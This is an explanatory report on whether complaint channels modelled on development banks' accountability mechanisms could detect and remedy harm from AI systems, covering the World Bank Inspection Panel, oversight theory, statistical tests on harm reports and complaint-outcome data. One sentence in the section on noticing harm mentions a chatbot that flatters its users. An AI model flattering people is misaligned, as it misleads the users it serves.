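# Complaint channels for people harmed by AI systems: would they expose harmful behaviour and force remedies?

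## How complaint channels work and why they are proposed for AI

A complaint channel is a standing procedure that lets affected people report harm to a body that must consider the report. The body may then investigate, mediate or press for a remedy. Development banks, which finance dams, roads and power plants in poorer countries, have run such channels since 1994. Some researchers and campaigners now want similar ones for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that companies and public agencies use on people. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), for example, proposes judging responsible AI by whether people can challenge AI-related decisions and get a remedy when harm occurs.

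A complaint channel can succeed at detecting harm but fail at securing remedies, or the reverse. Detection means bringing to light harm that the institution has missed or ignored. It depends on the reporting rate, which is the share of harmed people who file a report, and on whether anyone compares the reports. A remedy is action that repairs harm already done, such as compensation or the reversal of a wrong decision, so a finding that someone broke a rule is not yet a remedy. Investigators may publish accurate findings that nobody acts on, or an office may quietly settle one person's grievance while the same fault continues to harm thousands of others.

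### The Narmada dam and the Inspection Panel

Before 1993, according to Inclusive Development International's *Access to remedy for corporate and development-related harm*, people harmed by publicly financed development projects had "few, if any, paths for recourse". A dispute over the Sardar Sarovar dam and canals on India's Narmada River changed that. The World Bank funded the scheme in the mid-1980s, and it involved resettling more than 120,000 people. Protests grew, and in 1991 the Bank's president, Barber Conable, ordered an independent review under Bradford Morse, a retired head of the United Nations Development Programme. According to the World Bank Inspection Panel's 25-year history, Morse's team reported in 1992 that the Bank had seriously breached its own policies and that a required environmental assessment was missing. The history also recounts that a Bank task force under Willi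 Wapenhans, a vice president, then described an "approval culture" that rewarded staff for pushing projects through with too little thought for their effects. So although the Bank already had rules, its staff had little to gain from reporting that a project broke them.

The Bank also came under pressure from the US Congress. A subcommittee heard testimony from people whom Bank projects had harmed, and threatened to cut off American money for the Bank's fund for the poorest countries unless the Bank set up an accountability mechanism, meaning a development bank's own complaint body, separate from the managers who run its projects. The Bank's Board of Executive Directors responded on 22 September 1993 by creating the Inspection Panel, with three members.

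The directors were nervous about the Panel, and some feared a flood of complaints. After one warned that individuals would file frivolous ones, the drafters required at least two complainants. They also dropped "independent" from the Panel's title, though the word remains in the first sentence of the World Bank resolution that created the Panel (1993). The flood did not come, and by May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints in all, according to IPS's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026).

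The Inter-American Development Bank followed with its own mechanism in 1994. In 1999 the World Bank Group created the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) for its two private-sector arms, one of which is the International Finance Corporation. The Asian Development Bank was the first to set up a separate problem-solving office alongside its investigators. African, European and Japanese lenders later adopted the same pairing, as Lorenzo (2024) describes in *Accountability Mechanisms of Multilateral Development Banks and the Law of International Responsibility*. The World Bank itself added a Dispute Resolution Service only in 2020. In June 2026 its boards voted to merge all three bodies into one, but the existing ones are still running in the meantime (World Bank, 2026).

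### One complaint from filing to monitoring

If a road project financed by the World Bank cuts a group of farmers off from their fields, a World Bank (2025) resolution governs how they can complain. The World Bank Inspection Panel's *How to File a Complaint (Request for Inspection)* explains the steps to the public.

The farmers must first raise the problem with the Bank's own staff. If the answer does not satisfy them, two or more of them, or a local representative, may write to the Panel in any language. They must describe the harm and connect it to a failure by the Bank to follow its policies, though they need not know which policy. They can ask the Panel to keep their names confidential to protect them from retaliation, meaning harm or threats meant to prevent or punish complaints. For newer projects, the right to complain ends fifteen months after the loan closes.

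The Panel decides whether to register the complaint, and a refusal ends the case. If the Panel registers it, the Bank's management has 21 business days to respond. Managers may show that they followed the rules, promise to start following them, or argue that the borrowing government is at fault.

Some complaints achieve their purpose at this early stage. In 1996 the Panel received handwritten petitions from 3,000 seasonal farmers in Bangladesh. They farmed river islands that surface only in the dry season, and a Bank-financed bridge had shifted the currents and left the islands under water. The planners had done their feasibility study in the rainy season, when the islands were submerged, so the resettlement plan left the farmers out. The farmers knew something that the planners' survey could not have shown. While preparing its response to the complaint, management agreed compensation guidelines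 with the borrower. The Panel had found substantial evidence that the Bank had broken its policies, but judged a full investigation unnecessary.

If our road farmers get no such offer, the Panel has another 21 business days to apply its entry tests and recommend whether to investigate. A complaint that passes the tests is called eligible and may go to mediation or investigation. The Panel cannot start either by itself, and the Board must authorise any investigation. This was a serious obstacle in the early years. Only two of the first 15 complaints led to investigations, and in four cases the Board rejected the Panel's recommendation to investigate. Managers had learned to submit last-minute action plans that made an inquiry look unnecessary. Since a reform in 1999, the Board may debate only technical points, such as whether there are two complainants. Over the next decade it approved all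 20 investigations that the Panel recommended.

The next step is an offer of dispute resolution, which is mediation between the complainants and those running the project, here the farmers and the borrowing government. Bank managers can attend only as observers, and only if both sides agree. Talks may last a year, or eighteen months if both sides consent, and either side can walk out. If they sign an agreement, the Panel closes the case without investigating, and the parties may keep the terms secret. That may well be the best result available to the farmers, but it hinders detection because nobody establishes whether the Bank broke its rules, and the next village along the road learns nothing. Lorenzo also objects that the parties can in effect waive the Bank's violations by agreement, and that they do not bargain as equals.

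If there is no agreement, the Panel carries out a compliance review, which investigates whether the Bank broke its own rules. The Panel has access to Bank staff and records, may visit the site with the government's consent, and generally finishes within six months. It investigates only the Bank, not the borrower. If it concludes that the farmers' losses did not stem from a failure by the Bank, it must say so without analysing the losses or their causes.

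The findings go to the Board. Management then has six weeks to propose an action plan, and must consult the farmers while drafting it. The plan contains management's commitments, which are explicit promises of corrective, remedial or preventive action made after a complaint. The Board approves the plan. The Panel may comment on how well management consulted the farmers, but the Board must not ask it whether the promised actions are adequate. Management monitors its own progress afterwards. The Panel checks that progress only if the Board agrees, and then looks only at the Bank's actions, usually with no more than one site visit.

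The Panel therefore cannot order compensation or any other remedy at any stage. It has no mandate even to recommend one, according to the *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) by the Task Force that the boards engaged to study a merger of the complaint bodies. The CAO has wider powers, since it can open investigations on its own initiative, recommend action and monitor the result, but it cannot compel a remedy either. In Lorenzo's analysis, full legal accountability requires an institution to justify its conduct, someone to assess that conduct against a standard, and the possibility of consequences. The banks' mechanisms provide for the first two but not the third.

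Complaint bodies that cannot force a remedy can still have influence. The World Bank Inspection Panel's first complaint, in October 1994, concerned Arun III, a planned hydroelectric dam in Nepal. Management insisted that it had followed every relevant policy, but the Panel found failures in the supervision of resettlement and questioned the project's economics. James Wolfensohn, who had just become the Bank's president, ordered a separate review, which judged the dam economically unviable. He withdrew the Bank's support in August 1995, although the Panel had no power to make him do so. Not everyone in the valley stood to gain from the decision, because the project included the area's first access road. Alvaro Umaña, a Panel member, remembered a woman there telling him that she wanted to see a car before she died.

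### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The case for applying this model to AI starts from the similar position of the people affected. The farmers in the road example have no contract with the World Bank, although their government does. Likewise, a job applicant rejected by screening software usually has no agreement with the company that built it.

Courts are often out of reach as well. The Bank may have immunity before national courts (Brosseau 2025). Stephanie Amoako and Megan Pearson, who advocate for communities harmed by development finance, argue in TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026) that where local courts are inaccessible or work badly, accountability mechanisms are often the only way to get a remedy. AI companies have no comparable immunity, but a lawsuit can easily cost more than a wrongly refused benefit is worth,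 and the evidence is on the company's servers.

The problem Wapenhans described also applies to AI. An institution that judges its own conduct has reasons to find it satisfactory, and much of the checking of AI systems is done in-house. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which argues for redress on the grounds that "accountability without a remedy is description," lists lack of independence as the limit of internal audits.

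Existing AI rules often leave this gap. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which examines AI instruments in the US state of North Carolina, records no complaint route for the state's Responsible Use Framework. A bill before the state's legislature would require developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general, but it also includes no procedure for individuals. The European Union's AI Act does let people complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act in a member state, but *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) notes that the Act guarantees them no compensation.

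There are four differences to keep in mind before reading the banks' record as a forecast for AI.

Harm from an AI system may be small for each person but spread over many people. The island farmers in Bangladesh lost their livelihoods together, in one place, and could fill a bag with petitions. When a faulty scoring system costs many people a few hundred dollars each, they do not know one another, and few will think the sum worth a complaint. Those who do complain may get only their own case corrected. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined how a municipality would handle complaints about one of its algorithms. Each complaint would go to the caseworker on the file, and according to the documentation, error rates were not tracked. So it was possible that nobody would put the complaints together, notice a systematic error and ask the developers to fix it.

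People may also not know that an AI system was involved. Banks have a mild version of this problem. The Task Force found that people affected by a project may not know that the World Bank finances it, though they can see the construction. Someone who receives a letter refusing a loan can't tell from it whether a clerk or a model made the decision, or whether similar applicants got a different answer.

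Responsibility is also split between the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it on or for people. Each can blame the other, much as World Bank managers can blame the borrower. The Bank dealt with this by limiting the Panel to the Bank's own failures, which keeps investigations manageable but leaves no one accountable for some harm. An AI complaint channel limited to deployers would leave a larger gap, because a single provider's error can recur at every organisation that uses its product. Courts have begun to consider providers' liability as well. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) cites a ruling in a case against the software company Workday, which held that AI service providers could be directly liable for employment discrimination.

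Finally, AI systems change faster than cases close. Given the Panel's time limits and the length of a typical investigation, a case without mediation takes roughly eleven months from registration to action plan. If mediation runs its full course and fails, the case takes nearly two and a half years. A dam will still be there when the case ends, but a provider may have replaced its model several times. Investigators could then examine the system that led to the complaint only if someone had kept the old version and its records. Software is easier to correct than a dam, because a provider can update it for every user at once, but an update does not help a person whom the earlier version turned down.

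## When individual reports reveal a pattern of harm

A public body that wants to know whether an AI system harms people can inspect the system's decisions itself or wait for complaints. The US Congress faces the same choice when it supervises federal agencies, and McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, named the two methods "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight. In police patrol oversight, Congress looks for trouble by reading documents, commissioning studies, sending observers into the field and holding hearings. In fire alarm oversight, Congress leaves the watching to citizens and interest groups and steps in when they object.

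McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators who want to be re-elected will prefer fire alarms to patrols. A patrol is expensive and may turn up problems that no voter cares about. An alarm costs Congress almost nothing, and answering it pleases a constituent. So a legislature that seldom inspects its agencies may still control them. But citizens need the means to raise an alarm. In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a lecture course at MIT, Magazinnik lists what Congress can give them: access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court, and help in acting together.

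Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a regulator with few inspectors and thousands of systems to watch will rely on complaints, and so will learn mostly about harms to people who are informed and organised. A trade association whose members lose sales because of a ranking algorithm can complain to the regulator, but job applicants rejected by a screening program usually lack all three kinds of help.

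The theory faces objections even when applied to congressional oversight of agencies. Rachel Potter, a political scientist whom Magazinnik cites, points out that agencies react to the procedures Congress imposes and can write their own rules to protect policies they favour. A company that designs its own complaint form has the same opportunity, for instance by leaving out a category for the harm it least wants to discuss. Cameron and Gordon, in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, add that an alarm's effect depends on whether its information can be verified and whether the people raising it have reasons to withhold something.

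### Noticing, blaming and claiming

Fire-alarm oversight also assumes that people know when something has hurt them. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path from injury to dispute into three steps. In "naming", a person recognises an experience as an injury. In "blaming", she sees it as someone's fault and believes something could be done about it. In "claiming", she takes the grievance to whoever she holds responsible and asks for a remedy. If the other side refuses or stalls, the claim becomes a dispute.

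In their example, shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation for years took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after a decade on the job. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only once the workers saw their condition as a problem (naming) and held the employer or manufacturer responsible (blaming).

Felstiner and colleagues wrote that most injuries that never become disputes drop out early, and suggested that naming "may be the critical transformation". They offered this as a hypothesis and admitted that it is hard to test, because asking workers about their symptoms may change what the workers notice. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a later review of 572 articles that apply or refer to the framework, complicates the sequence. It found many sorting mechanisms at work before a dispute begins, and stressed the role of institutions and of the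 people around the injured person.

Under this framework, a new complaint channel for AI harms will do little by itself, because it helps only with the last step, making a claim. An applicant refused by an AI system may conclude that her application was weak, or blame the clerk who signed the letter. Some people even like what harms them, such as a chatbot that flatters them. Felstiner and colleagues also warned that making it easier to claim can widen inequality. If educated and well-connected people are already more likely to recognise a harm and blame someone for it, a better complaints office gives them a further advantage.

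### Ten complaints or five cases

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000,000 decisions and 1% of them each harm a different person. That is 10,000 people harmed.

| Step | Share who pass | People left | Complaints if everyone passed this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | 20% | 2,000 | 50 |
| Blame the system | 50% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Know the channel | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| File a complaint | 10% | 10 | 100 |

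Ten complaints arrive, which is a reporting rate of 0.1%. Because the shares multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the number of complaints, but some have more room to rise than others. The share who know how to complain and the share who file could each rise tenfold, the share who notice the harm only fivefold, and the share who blame the system only twofold. On these numbers, the organisation that runs the channel would gain most by publicising it and making it easy to use. A line in each decision letter saying that a computer made the decision and explaining how to complain would increase both blaming and knowing. If both rose to 80%, 128 complaints would arrive.

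The number of people who notice the harm still limits the number of complaints. Even if everyone knew about the channel and used it, there could be at most 1,000 complaints, because 8,000 people never realised anything had gone wrong and another 1,000 blamed something else. If only 1% noticed the harm, the improved letter would bring in about six complaints. Felstiner and colleagues were therefore right about where most people drop out, though the cheapest improvements may come at later stages.

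Now suppose an inspector reviews 500 of the million decisions, chosen at random. At a harm rate of 1%, she should find about five harmful ones, and the chance that she finds none is below 1%. Complaints bring in more cases than a random check whenever the reporting rate (0.1% in the example) is higher than the share of decisions inspected (0.05%). This comparison depends on the size of the system but not on how common the harm is. With ten million decisions and the same harm and reporting rates, there would be 100 complaints, while the inspector would still find about five cases by reviewing 500 decisions. With 100,000 decisions, there would be one complaint, and the inspector would again find about five cases.

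Complaints work best when harm is rare but obvious. If a system gravely injures ten people in a million, a random sample of 500 will almost certainly miss all ten, but half of them might well complain. Random checks work best when people can't see the harm themselves, such as when a score is slightly lower than it should have been. They can also be used to estimate how common harm is. Five harmful decisions in a sample of 500 suggest a rate of about 1%, whereas ten complaints could mean that ten people were harmed or that 100,000 were. However, the inspector has to recognise harm from the file, which may leave out the people affected, as when planners in Bangladesh surveyed the river in the rainy season and recorded no island farmers.

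The example so far leaves out mistaken complaints. If one in 10,000 of the 990,000 unharmed people also complains, there will be 99 mistaken complaints alongside the ten genuine ones. A caseworker reading all 109 one by one may not be able to tell which are genuine.

### Testing whether one group complains too often

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out what an administrator can infer from a set of reports without first deciding which are true. They assume a database of reports about one system, unlike the existing catalogues of newsworthy AI accidents. People who deal with the system may or may not suffer a defined harm, and may or may not file a report. The administrator knows which groups each reporter belongs to, such as age or sex groups, and these can overlap. She also knows each group's share of all the people who dealt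 with the system.

If a group makes up 20% of loan applicants but 35% of the reports, it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. The administrator tests whether each group's factor exceeds a threshold chosen in advance, which Dai and colleagues call β.

Over-representation alone does not prove greater harm, because some groups may be more likely to complain. Dai and colleagues account for this with the report-to-incidence ratio, the probability that a person files a report, true or false, divided by the probability that a person suffers the harm. A ratio of 0.1 means one report for every ten cases of harm. If a group's ratio is at most 1.25 times the ratio for the whole population, an over-representation of at least 1.75 implies that the group's relative risk (its rate of harm divided by the population's) is at least 1.4.

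In the proof, R stands for a report, Y for harm, G for membership of the group, ρ for the population's report-to-incidence ratio and ρ_G for the group's.

1. By Bayes' rule, Pr(R | G) / Pr(R) = Pr(G | R) / Pr(G). The right-hand side is the group's share of reports divided by its share of the population, so it is at least 1.75.
2. By the definition of the ratio, Pr(Y | G) = Pr(R | G) / ρ_G and Pr(Y) = Pr(R) / ρ.
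3. Dividing the first of these by the second gives the relative risk: Pr(Y | G) / Pr(Y) = [Pr(R | G) / Pr(R)] × [ρ / ρ_G].
4. The first bracket is at least 1.75 and the second at least 1 / 1.25, so the relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4.

Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 applicants are harmed and 1,000 of them file reports. That is 0.1 reports per case of harm, so the group's ratio is at most 0.125. The group has 20,000 members, who filed 350 of the reports. Those reports imply at least 2,800 cases, so at least 14% of the group was harmed, compared with 10% of all applicants.

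The conclusion depends on the figure of 1.25, which nobody can learn from the reports themselves. If the group were 1.75 times as likely to report as everyone else, its 350 reports would correspond to 2,000 cases, and its risk would be exactly average. The test could just as easily miss a group that has twice the average risk but is half as likely to report, perhaps because its members fear retaliation, since its share of the reports would look normal. The test also never flags a fault that harms all groups equally, however bad it is.

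Dai and colleagues also interpret the test in a second way, which gives the group's actual rate of harm rather than a comparison with the average. This requires separate assumptions about the rates of true and false reports. Suppose that unharmed members of a group report at the population's average rate, and harmed members report at twice that rate. If the group is over-represented by a factor of 1.5, half of its members must have been harmed. In general, the rate of harm is at least (β − f) / (t − f), where t and f are the group's rates of true and false reporting, each divided by the population's average reporting rate, and t is larger than f.

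### How many reports it takes

An administrator would not want to wait until the end of the year to run this test. But if she runs an ordinary statistical test after each new report, each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and eventually one will occur. Sequential tests use a stricter threshold to keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, no matter how often she tests. Dai and colleagues also divide this permitted probability among the groups, because she is testing many at once.

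One of their tests works like a bet. For each group, the administrator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. The odds are set so that she can't expect to gain unless the group's true share of reports exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 35% and she bets at half strength. A report from the group multiplies her stake by 1.325, and any other report multiplies it by 0.825. If the group's true share is 35%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so a very large stake is evidence that the share is higher. With 29 groups and a permitted error of 10%, she raises the alarm when any group's stake reaches 290. An algorithm adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.

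The other test counts the group's reports and compares the count with the expected number plus a margin. Dai and colleagues ran a strict version, whose guarantee holds for any number of reports, and a faster version, whose guarantee is only approximate when there are few reports. The number of reports the strict version needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the group's share of reports and the threshold, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. Small groups take the longest to flag, because even a large relative excess of their reports is a small share of all reports.

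Dai and colleagues first tried the tests on a harm that doctors had already established. COVID-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men. They took the myocarditis reports in the US government's vaccine database in the order they arrived in 2021, and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With a threshold of 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. For the young men, the fast counting test needed only 34 reports and the strict one needed 69. Raising the threshold to 3 delayed the betting test's first alarm only to the 80th report.

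This result is impressive, but the circumstances were favourable. Dai and colleagues knew in advance to look for myocarditis, though they note that case studies published in early 2021 could have given an administrator the same idea. They had to estimate how many people of each age and sex had been vaccinated. The database also includes reports that the law requires health professionals and manufacturers to file. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, doctors did much of the naming, and everyone concerned knew that they had received a vaccine.

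Loan refusals are closer to what most people judged by an AI system experience. In 2021, journalists at The Markup found large racial disparities in US lenders' approval decisions, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues took 2019 records of about 183,000 applicants at three of the largest lenders and counted applicants as harmed if they were refused despite having low debts relative to their income. No complaints existed, so they simulated them under three assumptions about who reports. They tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age, and repeated each test 100 times with the reports in random order. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test raised its first alarm.

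| Threshold β | Refused applicants with healthy finances report most | Every refused applicant reports | Refused applicants with weak finances report most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

In the slowest case, one of the 100 runs had raised no alarm after 40,000 reports. The strict counting test never raised an alarm under those conditions.

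The groups that the betting test flagged first were worse off, with a true relative risk that averaged between 1.65 and 1.98, even though some groups in the simulation over-reported by much more than the thresholds allowed for. The fast counting test was less dependable. With a threshold of 1.6 and mostly weak applicants reporting, it stopped after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05, which is hardly any extra harm. The test correctly found that these groups were over-represented among the reports, but the reports did not reflect the harm that Dai and colleagues were looking for.

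These numbers are less encouraging when applied to the invented example. If one harmed person in 1,000 complains and every complaint is genuine, 638 complaints require 638,000 harmed people. Even 61 complaints, the number of reports that was enough for the vaccine, would require 61,000. A few hundred reports can be enough to reveal a pattern, but a channel that few people notice or use may take years to collect them, and by then the provider may have replaced the model.

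### Few problems or few complaints?

It would help to measure how readily different groups report problems, since so much depends on it. But a neighbourhood with few complaints may have few problems, or many that nobody reports. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) presents a way to tell these cases apart without sending anyone out to count the problems.

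Liu and colleagues used residents' complaints to their city about things like fallen trees, where several people often report the same incident. The first report shows that the incident exists. Liu and colleagues then count further reports of it until the city inspects or repairs it, or until a fixed period such as 100 days has passed. If people report independently and at a steady rate, the number of these duplicates divided by the total observation time gives the reporting rate. For example, if the city receives 20 duplicates about 40 fallen branches over a combined 400 days after their first reports, the rate is 0.05 reports per branch per day, so a branch lies on the ground for an average of 20 days before anyone reports it.

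The count has to exclude each incident's first report. Incidents that nobody reports never enter the data, so every incident in the data has at least one report, and counting that report would make residents seem to report more often than they do. The choice of when to stop counting also matters, because always stopping just before the second report would leave no duplicates in the count.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made between 2017 and 2020, and to more than 900,000 reports in Chicago. People reported dangerous problems much faster than minor ones. But for the same kind of problem, reports took about twice as long in Queens as in Manhattan. Hazardous trees in poor condition were first reported after an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage involving roots, sewers or pavements, the averages were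 111 and 221 days. The differences between smaller areas were even larger, with some neighbourhoods reporting problems three times as fast as others.

In New York, areas with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger white population reported problems faster. Each association was modest. For example, a one-standard-deviation rise in the white share of the population was associated with a reporting rate about 6% higher. Population density mattered more, because more people walk past a tree on a crowded street. In Chicago the reporting rate also varied with neighbourhood and urgency, but some demographic patterns differed, so the New York figures are not a general rule about who complains.

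In New York, areas with more recorded incidents per tree had, if anything, slightly lower reporting rates, so an official who took a low count as a sign that residents were not reporting would have sent help to the wrong places. Slow reporting was also only part of the delay. Residents of the Bronx reported the most dangerous trees quickly, but the city was slow to deal with them. The parks department, which worked with the researchers, has considered inspecting areas with low reporting rates without waiting for complaints.

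The method depends on several people independently coming across the same incident. Liu and colleagues say it suits public problems such as potholes but does not easily handle private ones such as bed bugs in a flat. A refused loan is private in this sense because only the applicant sees the refusal. The method could work for some AI faults that many users meet separately, much as Liu and colleagues suggest for software bugs. If a city's chatbot gives everyone the same wrong answer about parking permits, complaints about that answer after the first are duplicates. For individual decisions, a random check would be the better measure. In the invented example, five harmful decisions in a sample of 500 suggest that about 10,000 people were harmed, so ten complaints imply a reporting rate of about 0.1%. An inspector with a larger sample could estimate this rate for each group, and so estimate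 the reporting bias that Dai and colleagues have to assume.

### Someone has to put the complaints together

None of these methods works if complaints stay in separate files. Testing for over-representation requires someone to record which system each complaint concerns and which groups the complainant belongs to. It also requires the deployer to disclose what share of all the people the system assessed belong to each group. Counting duplicates requires someone to notice that two complaints describe the same fault and log them as duplicates.

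Caseworkers in the Dutch city studied in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* use a program called Avola, which applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and recommends a decision. Each complaint goes to the caseworker on the file, and possibly nobody compares them, so a pattern of harm could easily go unnoticed. In the city's impact assessment, officials answered a question about error measurement by writing that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Avola sends incident reports to the contractor that built it, but a participant from a civil society organisation could not tell whether these concern people's cases or are merely technical logs. The researchers, who worked with eight participants, found no evidence that the program had violated anyone's fundamental rights, and did not show that systematic errors had gone uncorrected.

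The city's ombudsman would be a natural place to look for patterns, because the municipality has to cooperate with the ombudsman's investigations. But people usually go to the ombudsman only after the municipality has failed to satisfy them, and some may give up before then. If ten people complained about Avola and one in ten persisted that far, the ombudsman would receive a single complaint.

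## What became of 2,270 complaints against development banks

Perhaps nobody compares the complaints about Avola, but researchers have compared those about development banks. Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction?* (2025) covers all 2,270 complaints that people filed with 16 accountability mechanisms from 1994 to 2022. Accountability Counsel is a non-profit that also represents complainants, so it has an interest in showing that the mechanisms fall short and that help from organisations like itself makes a difference. But it has put its data online for others to check.

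### How the researchers counted promises

The researchers searched public investigation reports, management action plans and mediated agreements for every commitment they could find. They sorted the commitments into broad categories, such as compensation or livelihoods, and narrower types, such as cash or job training. They also recorded whether anyone had reported carrying them out. A company's agreement to pay for lost land, dig a well and consult the villagers in future would count as three commitments. Each commitment counts once whatever its value, so an apology counts the same as new homes for a hundred families.

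A published report or signed agreement alone did not count as a result. The mechanisms' own statistics mostly don't cover what happened afterwards, and Accountability Counsel found no mechanism that systematically and publicly tracked commitments across all its cases.

The European Investment Bank has the second-largest number of complaints, but the researchers left it out of most of the analysis. It publishes too little about what happens afterwards for them to distinguish undisclosed remedies from missing ones. When its complaint body finds fault and recommends a remedy, the bank's managers need not publish an action plan. They are supposed to follow any recommendation they do not object to, but the bank usually does not disclose how they did so. Eighty-three of its complaints led to an agreement or a finding that the bank had broken its rules, but the researchers found no public commitment.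 The next-highest number of such complaints was 13, at the World Bank Group's CAO.

The researchers also conducted 45 interviews about 25 of the complaints. They reached most of the communities involved through campaign groups, so people who complained without support are probably under-represented. They avoided interviewing some people for fear of reviving traumatic experiences, so the interviews may leave out some of the worst cases.

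### Most complaints end before anyone investigates

Without the European Investment Bank, the researchers had 1,796 closed complaints.

| Stage reached | Complaints | Share of closed complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1,796 | 100% |
| Found eligible | 448 | 25% |
| At least one public commitment | 255 | 14% |
| At least one commitment reported fully completed | 174 | 10% |

Of the 1,541 complaints that ended without a public commitment, 1,348 (87%) never passed the entry tests. In an earlier analysis by the same organisation, *Charting the path of every single complaint*, Tsutsui (2024) concluded that "the most likely outcome for a complaint process is nothing."

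The results are better for eligible complaints, but Accountability Counsel gives two figures for how many had at least one completed commitment. The body of the study puts it at 193 of 448 (43%), while the summary puts it at 31%, with 46% having a commitment of any kind. The study does not explain why the two completion figures differ. According to a footnote, the 193 includes complaints that a mechanism later merged with others, which may be why it exceeds the 174 in the table. Using 174 would still give 39%, which is higher than the summary's 31%.

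The summary's percentages are probably based on a larger number of eligible complaints. If the 255 complaints with commitments are 46% of that number, and the 174 with completed commitments are 31%, about 555 complaints were eligible. The summary may instead include the European Investment Bank, which raises the number of complaints with commitments to 280. In that case, about 615 eligible complaints would fit the percentages.

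The figures in the body are at least consistent with one another. On average, 73% of eligible complaints produced an investigation report or a mediated agreement, and over 80% of those produced a commitment. Multiplying the two gives about 58%, close to the 57% from 255 out of 448. Whichever figure is right, fewer than half of eligible complaints led to even one commitment that someone reported as kept.

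### Why mechanisms turn complaints away

*The Eligibility Bottleneck* (Lenci and Manes, 2021) examined the reasons mechanisms gave for rejecting complaints. Most often, the mechanism published no reason. The most common published reason was that the complaint fell outside the mechanism's mandate, for example because it was about fraud or procurement rather than social or environmental harm. A mechanism may forward such a complaint to the right office, but outsiders often can't check whether it did.

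Timing was another common reason. Mechanisms typically refuse complaints that arrive before the bank approves financing or after that financing ends, although a project can displace people in either period. A further 79 complaints failed because they contained too little information or because complainants had not first tried to settle the matter elsewhere.

These reasons for rejection don't depend on whether the harm was real. Lenci and Manes accept that many complaints fall well outside a mechanism's remit and that it should redirect them early. But a village that files two months too late may have lost as much land as one that files on time. So we can't count all 1,348 rejected complaints as failures to help victims, or conclude from them that most complainants have no case.

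It is also unclear how the acceptance rate has changed. Lenci and Manes found that mechanisms had accepted 42% of complaints, while the 2025 figures imply 25%. Mechanisms may have become stricter, but the records also changed. Tsutsui worked with 1,803 complaints to 18 mechanisms through 2023, yet the 2025 study has 2,270 complaints to only 16 mechanisms through 2022. The researchers must have added older complaints between the two studies. If mechanisms had rejected most of these immediately, the share accepted would fall even if mechanisms had not become stricter.

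Passing the entry tests does not guarantee an investigation. *Shadow Eligibility Barriers* (Araabi, 2022) found that 143 eligible complaints, 28% of the total at the time, closed without mediation or an investigation. Mediation most often failed to happen because the mechanism did not offer it, and most of those complaints had gone to the World Bank Inspection Panel, which could not. Among eligible complaints that did not go to mediation, the company or government refused to take part in a quarter, the complainants refused in 14%, and both sides refused in 6%.

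Eligible complaints that had no compliance review were usually stopped by a decision inside the institution. The mechanism considered its involvement unnecessary in over 40% of these cases and rejected 28% at "appraisal", a preliminary judgement of how serious the concerns are. The bank's board blocked at least 4%. Boards had that power under only four of the 14 mechanisms in the data, but at the Inter-American Development Bank, board refusals accounted for almost half of the eligible complaints that went no further.

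Araabi objects that appraisal defeats its own purpose, because investigators should be the ones to find out how serious the harm is. A small office has to choose its cases, as Araabi acknowledges. But if it drops complaints for lack of evidence, it will mostly investigate harms that complainants can already prove, and a complaint channel set up to detect harm needs to find the others too.

### Support from campaign groups

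Mechanisms accepted 26% of complaints made without the support of a civil society organisation and between 65% and 79% of those made with it, depending on whether the supporting group was local, international or both. Accountability Counsel could confirm support for only 290 of 2,147 closed complaints (a count that, unlike the acceptance rates, includes the European Investment Bank), but complaints with confirmed support made up 42% of those that led to commitments. Among complaints that led to commitments, those with support averaged about eight commitments, of which four were complete, and the others averaged about five, of which two and a half were complete.

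An experienced group can point out that a complaint lacks a date or names the wrong bank, so some of the difference is probably a real effect of its help. But groups with few staff choose which communities to help, and have reason to pick strong cases. The study doesn't separate these two effects. The records of who had help may also be incomplete. Accountability Console's *Complaint Outcomes*, the organisation's live database, lists support for 26% of complaints, about twice the share in the study, and for 49% of those with outcomes. If some complainants listed as unsupported did have help, the comparison is less reliable.

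Complaints with outside help have a much smaller advantage once commitments exist. Those who made them had completed 53% in supported cases and 48% in the others. Outside help seems to matter most for getting a complaint accepted and winning more commitments.

### What investigations and mediation produce

More than 80% of complaints that complete either a compliance review or dispute resolution produce at least one commitment. Tsutsui likewise found that investigations were very likely to conclude that the bank had broken its rules. This is good evidence that complaints accepted for investigation usually point to a real problem. But entry tests and appraisals remove many weak cases as well as some strong ones, so rejected complaints would not necessarily have succeeded at the same rate. Mediations that collapse may also not count as completed, which would leave them out of the 80% figure.

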